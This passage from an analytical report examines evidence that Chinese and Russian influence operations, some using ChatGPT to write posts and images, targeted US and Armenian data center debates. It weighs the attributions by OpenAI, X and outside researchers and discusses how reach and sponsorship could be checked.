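OpenAI has argued that investigators should not judge operations by engagement alone. In *OpenAI's AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, it acknowledged that the campaign against Takaichi had drawn little engagement, but proposed also measuring "institutional capacity", meaning the hundreds of operators and thousands of accounts that a police-linked user had described. Capacity matters because a government with a large standing team can try again, but it measures effort rather than reach. OpenAI published no staff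 or account numbers for the data center team, so readers can't apply this measure to that operation.

Unseen posts can help an account look established before it tries to persuade anyone. In its work reports, the data center team called for credible accounts that would last. If the team carried out its plan, this could explain some dull posts on Facebook, but not the accounts Linvill found. Those accounts posted about capacity auctions from the start and were gone after two or three posts.

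Someone with a large following might also share an obscure post later. Secondary Infektion was ignored for years but jumped to Category Five when Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of Britain's opposition, publicised US-UK trade documents that the operation had planted online. A Spamouflage video about the pandemic reached a new audience when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo concluded that researchers should document failing operations carefully so that they can recognise the operators if one succeeds.

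The data center posts were less likely to be revived like that. X had suspended the accounts in Linvill's archive, so a politician could no longer find their posts there. Corbyn also had a reason to use the leaked documents, because he could not have found them in a newspaper. The data center posts linked to news stories, which a politician who liked the argument could cite instead.

However, they may have failed partly because X acted against them. In a 2022 tweet reported by Business Insider, DiResta said that such networks stay small and have little impact only if platforms and others keep disrupting them. If X had left the January accounts alone, some might have found followers. DiResta considers the data center posts typical of Chinese campaigns that publish a lot of mediocre material and get no engagement, but she still thinks failed operations are worth removing.

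*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works for operations that seek to go viral but fits poorly for those that don't need a large audience. It cites a 2025 case in which the AI company Anthropic found a business using fake personas to promote clients' political narratives. Anthropic called for ways to assess operations that build relationships and join communities.

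Some of the data center team's other work needed to persuade only one or two people. The team requested messages for a YouTuber that were meant to get a former Chinese police officer to criticize America. Linvill's search for posts about capacity auctions can't show whether the team sent these messages or whether they worked.

### What would show an effect on opinion

X could answer much of the question about reach by publishing the posts from the 200 accounts it disclosed, with dates and view counts that exclude views by other fake accounts. This would show how many times real users saw the posts, but not what they thought of them.

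To measure an effect, researchers would need to know what the same people thought about data centers before and after January, and which of them had seen the posts. For the opinions before January, they would have to rely on a survey that had already asked the right questions. They would also need a fair comparison group, because people whose feeds include posts about electricity prices may already be angrier about their bills than other people are, and researchers could mistake that anger for an effect of the posts. The best evidence would come from cases where exposure was random, for example if X's ranking system had happened to show a post to some users and not to others with similar interests.

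Even a good study would probably find no effect on national opinion, because the audience was too small. If 3,000 American adults saw the posts and all of them changed sides, national opinion would move by about a thousandth of a percentage point. By comparison, Axios reported that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between surveys in early spring and August, which represents roughly 30 million adults.

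An effect on one town would be easier to find. Researchers could search the records of local hearings in PJM's region for cartoons or distinctive phrases from the posts, then ask the people who used them where they had seen them. If a resident cited a genuine news story that also appeared in the posts, that would be weak evidence, since the resident could have read the story directly.

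## Other networks found by researchers, in the United States and abroad

Other researchers who monitor Chinese accounts have found a second, fairly small group of accounts posting about AI and data centers, regular coverage in state media, and a Russian campaign against one data center in Armenia. Nobody has published evidence of a large covert campaign against data centers in the United States. If the accounts that OpenAI and X disclosed belonged to one, these researchers should have found more of it.

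### Graphika's 119 accounts

Graphika, the company that named Spamouflage, found 119 inauthentic accounts on ten platforms and linked them to that network, NewsRadio WFLA reported in August, citing a Politico story from 10 June. The accounts posted AI-generated messages and images about AI, data centers and technological competition between the United States and China.

This is the best evidence that more than one Chinese operation took up the subject. OpenAI did not attribute either of its June clusters to Spamouflage, so Graphika probably found separate activity, though the two companies may have looked at some of the same accounts and reached different conclusions. Graphika also found activity well beyond X, the only platform Linvill searched.

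But the 119 accounts were spread across ten platforms, an average of about 12 on each. The station did not report what share of the posts concerned data centers or how much engagement they got. Graphika said in June that, with two limited exceptions, it had seen no evidence of a large, organised foreign campaign behind online discussion of data centers. The exceptions were a group of accounts with AI-generated profile pictures and a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may have existed mainly to make money.

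### Accounts posing as American voters

Graphika's *The #Americans*, published four days before the November midterm elections, described three sets of pro-China activity on X. Some of the accounts posed as US voters. All three relied on older accounts that had previously posted about other topics.

An account called SpeedySMM, with 13,700 followers, seems to have replaced one of the same name that Graphika had linked to Spamouflage. It attacked Democratic leaders during the government shutdown of October 2025 and criticised immigration policy. Four other accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity promoted "Josiah Taylor", a conservative persona with 14,700 followers. The largest account, Coolture, had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a Philippine culture blog. After two years of silence, it began posting pro-China material, posts for and against Trump, and posts supporting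 the American Communist Party. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or bought it, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

Graphika's key findings cover elections, party politics and social issues, and do not include AI or data centers among their themes. Some of the accounts may have mentioned data centers, but their operators had other priorities, even just before an election in which AI was a prominent issue. One account did post an AI-generated video criticising the democratic process.

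Most of the engagement came from other accounts in the same networks, though SpeedySMM also regularly got responses from real users. The January data center posts failed for lack of an audience, and taking over an account like Coolture is one way to get one. But Coolture's followers presumably followed it for posts about Philippine culture, and many of them can't vote in Ohio.

Linvill told the Associated Press that there was "no chance" Spamouflage would sway any real political conversation, because it is so bad at imitating Americans. He thought it had been more effective at silencing people, through its frequent attacks on members of the Chinese diaspora. The team that wrote about data centers also tried to harass one of them, Li Ying.

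### Two Six's study of pro-China accounts

In *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, the American national security contractor Two Six Technologies tried to measure persistent fake accounts across X, whereas Graphika studies particular networks. Two Six compared pro-Russia and pro-China accounts in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It included accounts that shared content favorable to one of the two countries, did not openly belong to that country's government, and either posted automatically or misrepresented who ran them. It did not claim that the governments were behind the accounts.

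To find them, Two Six combined analysts' judgement with two kinds of machine learning. Unsupervised models group unlabelled accounts that behave alike. Supervised models learn from accounts that people have labelled, then classify new ones. On average, 86% of the accounts the models flagged met the definition (precision), and the models caught 83% of the accounts that met it (recall).

If the models flagged 10,000 accounts, about 8,600 would be correct and 1,400 would be mistakes, and the models would have missed roughly another 1,760. The true total would be about 10,360, so the count would be nearly right even though one flagged account in seven didn't belong. The mistakes matter more for measuring engagement, because a wrongly flagged person who admires China may have real friends who like their posts. Both rates also depend on the labelled accounts that Two Six used to check its models,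 which its public summary does not describe.

Two Six found that pro-China and pro-Russia accounts posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024, even though AI makes posts easier to write. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The share of original posts with images doubled among pro-China accounts and more than quadrupled among pro-Russia ones. Pro-China accounts also used more English and posted at a slower, more human pace.

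Two Six concluded that operators were probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them. This fits the data center team's use of ChatGPT for cartoons and idiomatic English. But the number of posts could also have fallen because X got better at catching accounts that post often, or because the operators had less money, and the totals alone don't show which.

In 2025 the pro-China accounts began to emphasise China's strength in AI compared with America's. China's dominance in the AI race was one of their main narratives in both 2025 and 2026, though Two Six's summary does not give that narrative's share of posts. It is hardly an argument against data centers, since an American who believes that China is winning may well want to build more of them.

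Few people responded to these posts. The typical account got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russia accounts each year, which had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. Two Six reported no similar group of pro-China accounts.

The study would have excluded the data center accounts that Linvill found, because they met two of its criteria for exclusion. Two Six left out accounts that post only about another country's politics without mentioning China or Russia, as well as "burner" accounts that exist to share a single narrative. The exclusions may also explain why Two Six counted at most 11,000 active pro-China accounts while X reported a bot farm of about 200,000. Many accounts in the farm may have been inactive, short-lived or silent about China.

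### What Clemson had found by June

Linvill told NPR "We haven't found much," referring to a coordinated Chinese effort against data centers. The story, Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, appeared on 10 June, the day OpenAI published its report. Linvill said that China's social media bots weren't talking much about data centers. He couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but he saw no need for it to, because real people were already making the same arguments. Experts who spoke to WIRED for *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* likewise thought that any foreign interference was probably just adding to existing tensions.

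When Linvill spoke to NPR, Clemson's archive probably already contained the 90 posts that he later found using OpenAI's report. Even a specialist group can therefore miss a campaign of about 100 posts when it doesn't know what to search for. Tens of thousands of posts would have been much harder to miss, so Linvill's June statement is decent evidence against a large campaign on X but weak evidence against small ones.

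Fewer people are looking for influence networks than a few years ago. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024, but it has since closed, as DiResta recounts. One of its last findings was that dozens of accounts Meta had identified as part of influence networks, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X.

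### State media coverage

Chinese state media covered the American dispute openly. In April the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* cited stories in China Daily, the Global Times and the broadcaster CGTN, as well as Russia's RT. In *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), Alethea, a Washington company that sells intelligence on online threats, counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media from January to June, or about four a day.

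About 46 Chinese articles presented China's computing infrastructure as a success and America's as a failure. English-language outlets ran headlines such as "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing". One published a satellite image of a data center in Gainesville, Virginia, and warned that AI development threatened Americans' physical and financial well-being. Chinese websites such as Sina and Sohu promoted China's success to domestic readers.

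Forty-six articles in six months is about one every four days, from outlets that publish around the clock. The 700 mentions are also hard to interpret without a comparison, because data centers were in the news everywhere. A fairer test would compare the share of coverage about data centers at China Daily with the share at Reuters or the Associated Press.

Richards (2026) found in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that nearly all of Alethea's examples translated, reposted or rewrote the work of American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Pro-Russian accounts had reposted thermal footage from the American broadcaster PBS. Chinese articles about household bills repeated concerns that Reuters, the Brookings Institution and the New York Times had already published. Alethea did not dispute this, but replied that foreign actors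 often don't fabricate anything, probably because they have realised they don't need to.

Alethea also told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise "would be dishonest". Its report still warns that conditions are right for "material disruption to infrastructure projects", a forecast that a count of articles does little to support.

One of Alethea's examples, which came from OpenAI's investigation, was a comic strip that people in China had made with ChatGPT to look as if a Maryland news outlet had published it. Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers* quotes the New York Times article on Alethea's research, which describes the same comic. Readers of the announcements by OpenAI, Alethea and X could easily have counted one operation three times.

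Linvill told NPR that Chinese state media seemed much more intent on promoting Chinese data centers than on attacking American ones. This is compatible with Alethea's description of the 46 articles, which did both at once. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) quoted a similar view from Samm Sacks, who studies technology relations between the United States and China. Sacks thought state media were probably "riding that wave" of division over AI rather than starting a campaign.

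State outlets also commented on their own role in the debate. Science and Technology Daily's *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (2026) blamed the business model of American utilities and told US politicians to address the public's legitimate concerns instead of using China as a scapegoat. The article serves China's interests, but a state outlet published it openly rather than through accounts posing as Americans.

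### Foreign pages that want clicks

In early June, AI industry groups gave reporters examples of posts against data centers from accounts based abroad. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) lists some from South Asia, Africa and Poland. The African account complained that homes near Meta's data center in Georgia had lost water pressure, a claim based on stories like one in the New York Times. The groups admitted they could not say precisely how many posts came from China or its proxies. None of these accounts was in China, but an account's location doesn't show who is paying for it.

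Many foreign-run pages probably exist just to earn advertising money. Alethea's account of foreign amplification includes Facebook groups run anonymously from Bangladesh, such as "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana", but Alethea did not tie them to any government.

The University of Alabama fan page that 404 Media described is an example of this business. Its post about the $26 million farm was based on a real case in Kentucky, which the spammer had moved to Alabama to suit the page's readers. Someone trying to stop a data center would have little reason to change the state. The post had 56 likes when 404 Media looked, and one commenter asked whether the case had happened in Kentucky.

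### Messaging in other countries

There is much less evidence of covert campaigns against AI or data centers outside the United States. The table grades what researchers and journalists reported in 2026.

| Place | What they reported | Evidence of a covert campaign against AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia | Three Russian fakes about one data center | Strong |
| European Union and UK | Open Chinese coverage of protests; ChatGPT requests in Italian from Tech and Tariffs | None on data centers, weak on AI |
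| Japan and Taiwan | Tech and Tariffs requests in Japanese and Traditional Chinese; attacks on Japan's prime minister | None on data centers, weak on AI |
| Canada and Australia | Nothing new; the Spamouflage attacks on rare earth companies date from 2022 | None |

The Armenian target was a data center with Nvidia chips that Firebird, a US and Armenian company, was building in the town of Hrazdan. *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026), by the security company Recorded Future, documented three fakes in the weeks before the data center's planned opening in July. Recorded Future judged that they very likely came from the Russian network it calls CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516.

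A little-watched video that appeared on 24 June imitated the technology website TechCrunch and warned of a huge earthquake near an AI project in Armenia. According to *False quake warning targets Armenia AI project*, the accompanying article predicted a magnitude 7.4 earthquake within 35 days and claimed that the US Geological Survey agreed, though seismologists can't make such specific predictions. The operators had registered the fake website's address three days earlier, and its design code matched that of previous CopyCop websites.

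The next fake article, on 30 June, used the name of a real reporter at Gizmodo, another technology site, to claim that Armenia's unreliable power supply could ruin the investment. Malashenko (2026), in *Gizmodo Did NOT Publish Article About $4 Billion Firebird Datacenter In Armenia*, found that the fake cited no outside sources or interviews and that the reporter's name linked to a page for someone else.

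The third fake, from 7 July, posed as a message from Iran's military threatening to strike the data center. It was by far the most viewed, with more than 1.6 million views, including over 1.4 million on a single post. Recorded Future took this as a sign that the campaign's audience was growing. But the three fakes had very different subjects, and a threat of war attracts attention whether or not the target is a data center, so the view count is poor evidence that people had become more receptive to claims about AI infrastructure.

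The attribution to Russia is well supported. The Gnida Project, an independent group, also traced the earthquake video to CopyCop. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that several organisations have attributed Storm-1516 to Russian state actors and that Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency.

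Russia seems to object more to Armenia's turn toward the West than to AI. DFRLab examined 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia, whose subjects included marriage scandals. *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue showing that the network targeted Armenia more often than any other country between April 2025 and April 2026. CopyCop had also spread a false story in March about an American-backed transport corridor there. Firebird's data center was a prominent American investment in a country that Russia was already targeting with disinformation, and Russia might have treated a large American factory the same way.

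Opposition to data centers in the rest of Europe has publicly named organisers. Jahangir (2026), in *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash*, interviewed three of them before protests planned for 15 countries in early November. At the time, more than 100 groups were calling for a moratorium on new projects. Police arrested over 200 people at a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam, and hundreds marched in Dublin. Data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015.

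Those details come from *Europe faces growing backlash against data centers amid resource concerns* (2026), an article by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The article quotes protesters by name and credits Dutch and Irish media for much of its information. Xinhua hardly ever covers protests in China so sympathetically, but it published this story under its own name.

No public report describes fake Chinese or Russian accounts joining these European protests. This may be partly because Alethea and the industry groups concentrated on the American debate. A fake account complaining in Dutch about power prices would also be easy to miss.

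### Using AI and arguing about AI

The Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed on 25 August used AI but did not try to influence what people think of AI. It promoted the International Burke Institute, a website that presented itself as an expert community based in Israel, and a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The site listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article about migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

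ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the site on five platforms, including LinkedIn and Substack, and replies inviting real Substack users to follow the institute. It also wrote German posts criticising Ukraine and drew logos for a dozen Telegram channels. The website's articles and country reports did not come from OpenAI's models. The operators had mostly copied them, apparently using machine translation as well.

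Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, independently checked some of the names. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert, denied any association with the institute. Two other listed experts had died before it was founded. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

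The Burke Institute case is evidence of how propagandists use chatbots, but not of Russia's view of data centers. The same is true of the pro-China campaign that Graphika found around a February vote for the Tibetan parliament in exile. The Armenian fakes concerned an AI data center, but they relied on imitation news sites and a stolen byline, which don't require AI. Data Center Bandwagon both used AI and argued about it, so it is easy to confuse with either kind of case.

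OpenAI rated the Burke Institute operation at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, above Tech and Tariffs. Typical posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

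## How the accounts were traced to China, and what outsiders can check

Tracing an influence operation to China can mean showing where the operators were, whom they worked for, or whether the Chinese government ordered the campaign. OpenAI published fairly good evidence of the operators' location, weaker evidence about their employers, and no evidence that anyone in government chose data centers as a target. X published no evidence for any of these.

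| Disclosure | Where the operators were | Whom they worked for | Whether the government ordered the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Likely China | Likely a private company with provincial government clients | No published evidence |
| Tech and Tariffs | Likely China | Unknown, though their vocabulary suggests police work | No published evidence |
| X's bot farm | China suspected, no reason given | Not stated | Not stated |

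### Where the operators were

OpenAI cited the same two pieces of evidence linking each cluster to China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs. People in Singapore and Malaysia also write Simplified Chinese, as do many Chinese emigrants. Using a VPN shows only that someone wanted or needed to hide their location. The evidence is stronger together because people in China need a VPN to use ChatGPT, while people in Singapore and Malaysia don't.

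The users' requests are better evidence. According to OpenAI, the people behind Tech and Tariffs asked for risk assessments of protests, school bullying, traffic enforcement, crowd movements in Shanghai, and petitioning, the Chinese practice of taking a grievance to higher authorities. Hardly anyone outside China needs a risk assessment of petitioners. Someone trying to frame China would have had to submit many of these routine requests in the hope that OpenAI was reading them.

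OpenAI still wrote "likely", and it did not publish other clues it may have had, such as sign-up details or users' active hours. The hours would be of limited help because China and Singapore share a time zone.

X called the accounts it disclosed "suspected Chinese" without giving a reason, although it can see where accounts log in. It now makes some of this information public by labeling accounts with the country where they are based. China blocks X, so people there normally connect through a VPN. Domino Theory reported that these users' accounts are typically labeled as based somewhere like Hong Kong or Taiwan, with a note that they connected through the Chinese Android app store. But X labels some accounts as based in China itself, which means they connect from Chinese addresses without a VPN. Ordinary users shouldn't be able to do that, so The Epoch Times and Human Rights in China, both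 critics of Beijing, inferred that the authorities had probably given these accounts direct access.

X could have said how many of the 200,000 accounts connected this way. A high number would have been evidence that the operators were in China and had official permission to use X, but it would not have shown that they were ordered to post about electricity.

A large network of Chinese accounts may help the Chinese government without working for it. During protests against the government in late 2022, spam accounts filled Twitter's Chinese search results with ads for sex and gambling, and many observers suspected Beijing. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) concluded that the spammers were trying to sell those services and had buried the protest posts by coincidence. In May 2024, a search for "Beijing" still brought up an ad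 for sexual services.

In January 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, took the opposite view and blamed Beijing for such spam while answering users' complaints about search (The Strategist, *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users*, 2026). Bier had access to login data that DFRLab lacked, so he may have been right, but outsiders can't tell without seeing that data.

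### Whom they worked for

OpenAI's most specific judgement is that the data center team probably worked in social media operations at a private technology company with provincial government clients. OpenAI most likely based this on the work reports that the team gave ChatGPT, since office workers write reports for a manager or a client. The team's attempts to harass the dissident Li Ying also suggest a government customer, because few private companies would pay for that. But OpenAI did not name the company or the provinces, or quote any passage that mentions a client.

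OpenAI was less sure about Tech and Tariffs. It found that the users' vocabulary was consistent with that of people associated with China's public security system, which includes the police, but it could not establish which institution they belonged to. The vocabulary is better evidence of what their work was about than of who employed them, because both a police officer and a contractor writing reports for the police would use such terms.

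One user called their accounts a "water army", which is good evidence of deception because it amounts to admitting that the accounts were an organised group. But Chinese internet users also apply the term to paid commenters who promote films and phones, so it is poor evidence that the user worked for a government.

### The companies that sell online influence

For background on this business, OpenAI linked to ChinaFile's *Message Control*, a study of how Chinese officials buy help with monitoring and controlling public opinion. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* says the study used about 3,100 government procurement notices from January 2007 to August 2020.

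*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) explains why so many Chinese public bodies pay companies to monitor what people say about them. An online complaint that escalates can damage an official's career, and a 2016 directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly. Customers now include courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices. Many companies compete for this work, often locally, and some also sell software for managing teams of commenters. The main functions of one such product are to monitor staff, simplify their tasks and evaluate their performance.

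Most of this work concerns Chinese websites, but complaints can also start abroad. Ohlberg found that a growing number of authorities want contractors who can cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts. Even some fifth-tier cities want this, though they have little contact with the outside world. A provincial government that paid for fake accounts on X would therefore not be unusual.

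ChinaTalk's *Selling China's Story* analysed hundreds of procurement announcements from 2013 to 2020 for work on overseas social media, and found them in every province and at every level of government. Some contracts have a company run all of an agency's social media for a set period. This work can be done entirely in the open, so the contracts are evidence of a market for reaching foreigners, only part of which involves fake personas.

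The best-documented contractor is GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked its internal documents, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). In them, GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to promote Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, apparently without much effect.

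GoLaxy denied running a bot network and said it was independent of the government. Former American officials told The New York Times that US spy agencies had information confirming that GoLaxy worked for Chinese intelligence. Current and former officials also said that Beijing might not direct the company's daily activities but certainly endorsed its information operations. Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. Even with hundreds of pages of internal documents and the views of intelligence officials, some doubt remained about who decided what at GoLaxy, and OpenAI has published far less about the data center team.

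No one has connected GoLaxy to either June cluster, and former officials said they had seen no evidence that it ran influence operations in the United States. But it had some of the same problems as the data center team. Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, it had each persona post from one device and keep to one time zone, which is slow to do for thousands of accounts.

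### Whether Beijing chose the subject

A contractor could write about PJM's capacity auction without any order from Beijing. A provincial client might have asked for posts critical of the United States and let the company choose the subjects. The staff might have filled a quota with whatever American news they found that week. Or the company might have wanted samples to show its next customer.

Contractors also suggest campaigns. The New York Times reported that in December 2023, before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion. Content can also change when a new contractor takes over. China Media Project studied advertisements on X for an account called "China Says", which had begun the year with landscapes and traditional culture. After a Shanghai marketing company took over in July, the advertisements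 became more professional and went to different audiences. By September, 70% of them were blunt statements about China's economic and geopolitical successes. The client may have wanted this change and hired the company to make it.

In other cases the government does choose the targets. Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne told Krebs on Security that the leaked files of I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, showed "how government targeting requirements drive a competitive marketplace". I-Soon's sponsors included the Ministry of State Security and the military, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS. But a client who wants Americans to distrust their technology companies can leave much more to the contractor than a spy agency that has to name the ministry whose emails it wants.

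*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes the system behind two surveillance companies, GoLaxy and Geedge Networks. China's top institutions set broad aims, the Academy of Sciences develops the technology, and companies spun off from the Academy sell it to state bodies. If the data center team worked in a similar system, it could have guessed from Beijing's well-publicised emphasis on AI alone that posts against American data centers would please a customer.

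The best argument for a central decision is that several groups took up American AI as a topic at around the same time, including the two clusters OpenAI reported, the Spamouflage accounts Graphika found, and Chinese state media. But they could all have been following the same American headlines. Shared instructions, or identical talking points posted on the same day by accounts run by unrelated companies, would be much stronger evidence.

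Some retellings went further than OpenAI's attribution. OpenAI wrote that the June case showed "PRC-origin influence operators testing narratives" against AI infrastructure. A brief from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, correctly mentioned the private company and its provincial clients, but then said the operation revealed "Beijing" testing those narratives. The headline *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) likewise attributed the campaign to China itself, when the accounts had been described only as likely originating there.

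OpenAI's report used "PRC-origin" for the operators' location, but its conclusion said that the posts' themes could help Beijing gain a strategic advantage in AI. A reader could easily infer from that possible benefit that Beijing had ordered the posts.

### OpenAI's and X's interest in data centers

OpenAI and X's owner both need data centers, and both would benefit if Americans came to associate opposition to data centers with China. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed to this conflict of interest after X's announcement. He said every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a Big Tech company with a "vested interest" in building them, TNW reported. Woolley advised taking such research "with a pinch of salt".

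By then, two companies outside Big Tech, Graphika and Alethea, had already reported activity from China. Alethea has a different interest from Big Tech's, because it sells what it calls "threat intelligence and narrative risk", according to Richards, and customers are more likely to pay for that if they feel threatened. Neither company independently established who ran the accounts that OpenAI and X disclosed, so Woolley's objection still applies to their attribution. Linvill's search confirmed that the posts existed and had failed, but he could not tell from his archive who had written them.

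OpenAI's defenders can point out that it reported the campaign's failure and called the debate genuine. "We didn't see any signs that they succeeded," Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, said in remarks quoted by NPR. That candor makes OpenAI's finding of a small audience more credible, but it lends less support to the attribution, because even a failed Chinese campaign is useful to people who want to blame China for opposition to data centers.

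A company's interests can also affect which cases it looks for and publishes, even if everything it publishes is true. OpenAI's record is reassuring here, because it has also reported small campaigns that had nothing to do with data centers. Its August report found that the Russian operation reached relatively small audiences, and it had also reported small, unsuccessful campaigns against Philippine and Japanese politicians. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would be as quick to expose a covert campaign in favor of building data centers.

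The same defense is less convincing for X, which called the debate legitimate but did not say that the campaign had failed, so its missing evidence is harder to excuse. X had one reason for restraint, since a social network gains little by announcing that it has hosted 200,000 fake accounts. Linvill also found some of the accounts in an archive that X doesn't control, which is evidence that X did not invent them.

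### How outside checking used to work

A few years ago, outside researchers could have examined the accounts directly. In October 2018, Twitter began publishing an archive of suspected foreign influence operations, which X describes as the industry's first. After Twitter found and removed a network, it gave the posts and account data to outside groups such as the Stanford Internet Observatory. Researchers there and elsewhere worked out whom the accounts had impersonated, how they had coordinated and whether anyone had paid attention to them.

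The researchers also checked the company's attribution by looking for evidence about the same operators on other platforms. DiResta recalls that this evidence sometimes supported the company's description and sometimes didn't. The researchers investigated covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon as well as those by America's rivals.

Twitter shared the data on its six Chinese and Iranian networks on 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought the company. When the observatory published its analysis the following week, Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, promoted it, and Musk retweeted him. But within months, according to DiResta, congressional investigators and the "Twitter Files", articles based on internal company documents, were portraying contacts among platforms, researchers and officials as a censorship conspiracy. Roth later said that nearly all of the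 10 to 15 employees who had worked on sharing data with researchers had left.

DiResta has a stake in this dispute, since she helped run the observatory's election project, one of the main targets of those accusations, but other accounts support much of what she says. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the university seemed to have decided the lab was more trouble than it was worth. Stanford strongly denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its work would continue under new leadership, but it did not dispute the pressure. In the same statement, it expressed concern about lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry".

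Researchers also lost a way to search on their own for networks that Twitter had not already caught, which data on removed accounts does not cover. In February 2023, Twitter told them it would end free academic access to its API, which had given them data on about 10 million tweets a month. The Japan Times (2023) reported that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform because of this and other restrictions. That number came from interviews and a survey of planned projects, so it probably missed some.

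By August 2025, according to The New York Times, the Trump administration had also dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that warned the public about foreign influence. American spy agencies still collected information on it, but outsiders can't check what those agencies keep secret.

### What OpenAI and X could publish now

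X could start by releasing the names, posts, creation dates, suspension dates and view counts of the 200 accounts that posted about AI and energy, along with a random sample of the other 199,800 accounts. To support its suspicion about China, it could say what share of the accounts had connected directly from Chinese addresses and why it thinks they belonged to one farm. It could do this without publishing anyone's exact login address.

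X already has a suitable program on paper, the Moderation Research Consortium, through which Twitter shared the 2022 data. On the program's page, X promises further data sets on persistent manipulation campaigns. Giving the data to vetted researchers first would also limit the harm to any real users whom X had wrongly included.

OpenAI could publish the work reports with names and sensitive details removed. Passages that mention clients, assignments or reasons for choosing data centers as a topic would be the most useful, since an instruction from a government office would be direct evidence of who ordered the campaign. OpenAI could also release the account numbers, dates and matching X accounts missing from its June report. It might reasonably withhold technical details that would help the next team avoid detection.

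In September 2025 the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of GoLaxy's internal files. Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein, who discovered the files, had earlier described the company's propaganda as "operational" and "sophisticated". The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, then compiled and analysed the documents itself. Ohlberg reports that researchers found that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and not yet engaged in sophisticated campaigns.

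With even the name of the company behind the data center posts, researchers could search Chinese procurement records to see which governments had hired it and what they had asked for. Military and intelligence agencies typically keep such details out of the records, so finding nothing would not rule them out as clients. But OpenAI said this company's clients were provincial governments, and ordinary provincial departments publish many of their contracts.

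## Reactions from politicians, industry, Beijing and critics

American politicians and investors were blaming China for opposition to data centers before OpenAI or X published anything about it. Many of them treated three claims as one: that people in China posted about data centers, that China pays American opponents, and that China caused the opposition. OpenAI and X offered evidence only of the posting. Proving payment would require bank records, tax filings or contracts, and proving that China caused the opposition would require showing that residents would not have objected on their own.

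Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told an industry conference on 4 March that China and Russia might be feeding misinformation to the American press. He said he was not sure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S.* (2026).

### Kevin O'Leary's "two cells" in Utah

In April 2026 Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television show Shark Tank, announced plans for Stratos, a data center campus on 40,000 acres in Box Elder County, Utah. *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a public meeting on 4 May at which protesters shouted "Shame!" before the county commissioners left the room and approved the project in an online vote.

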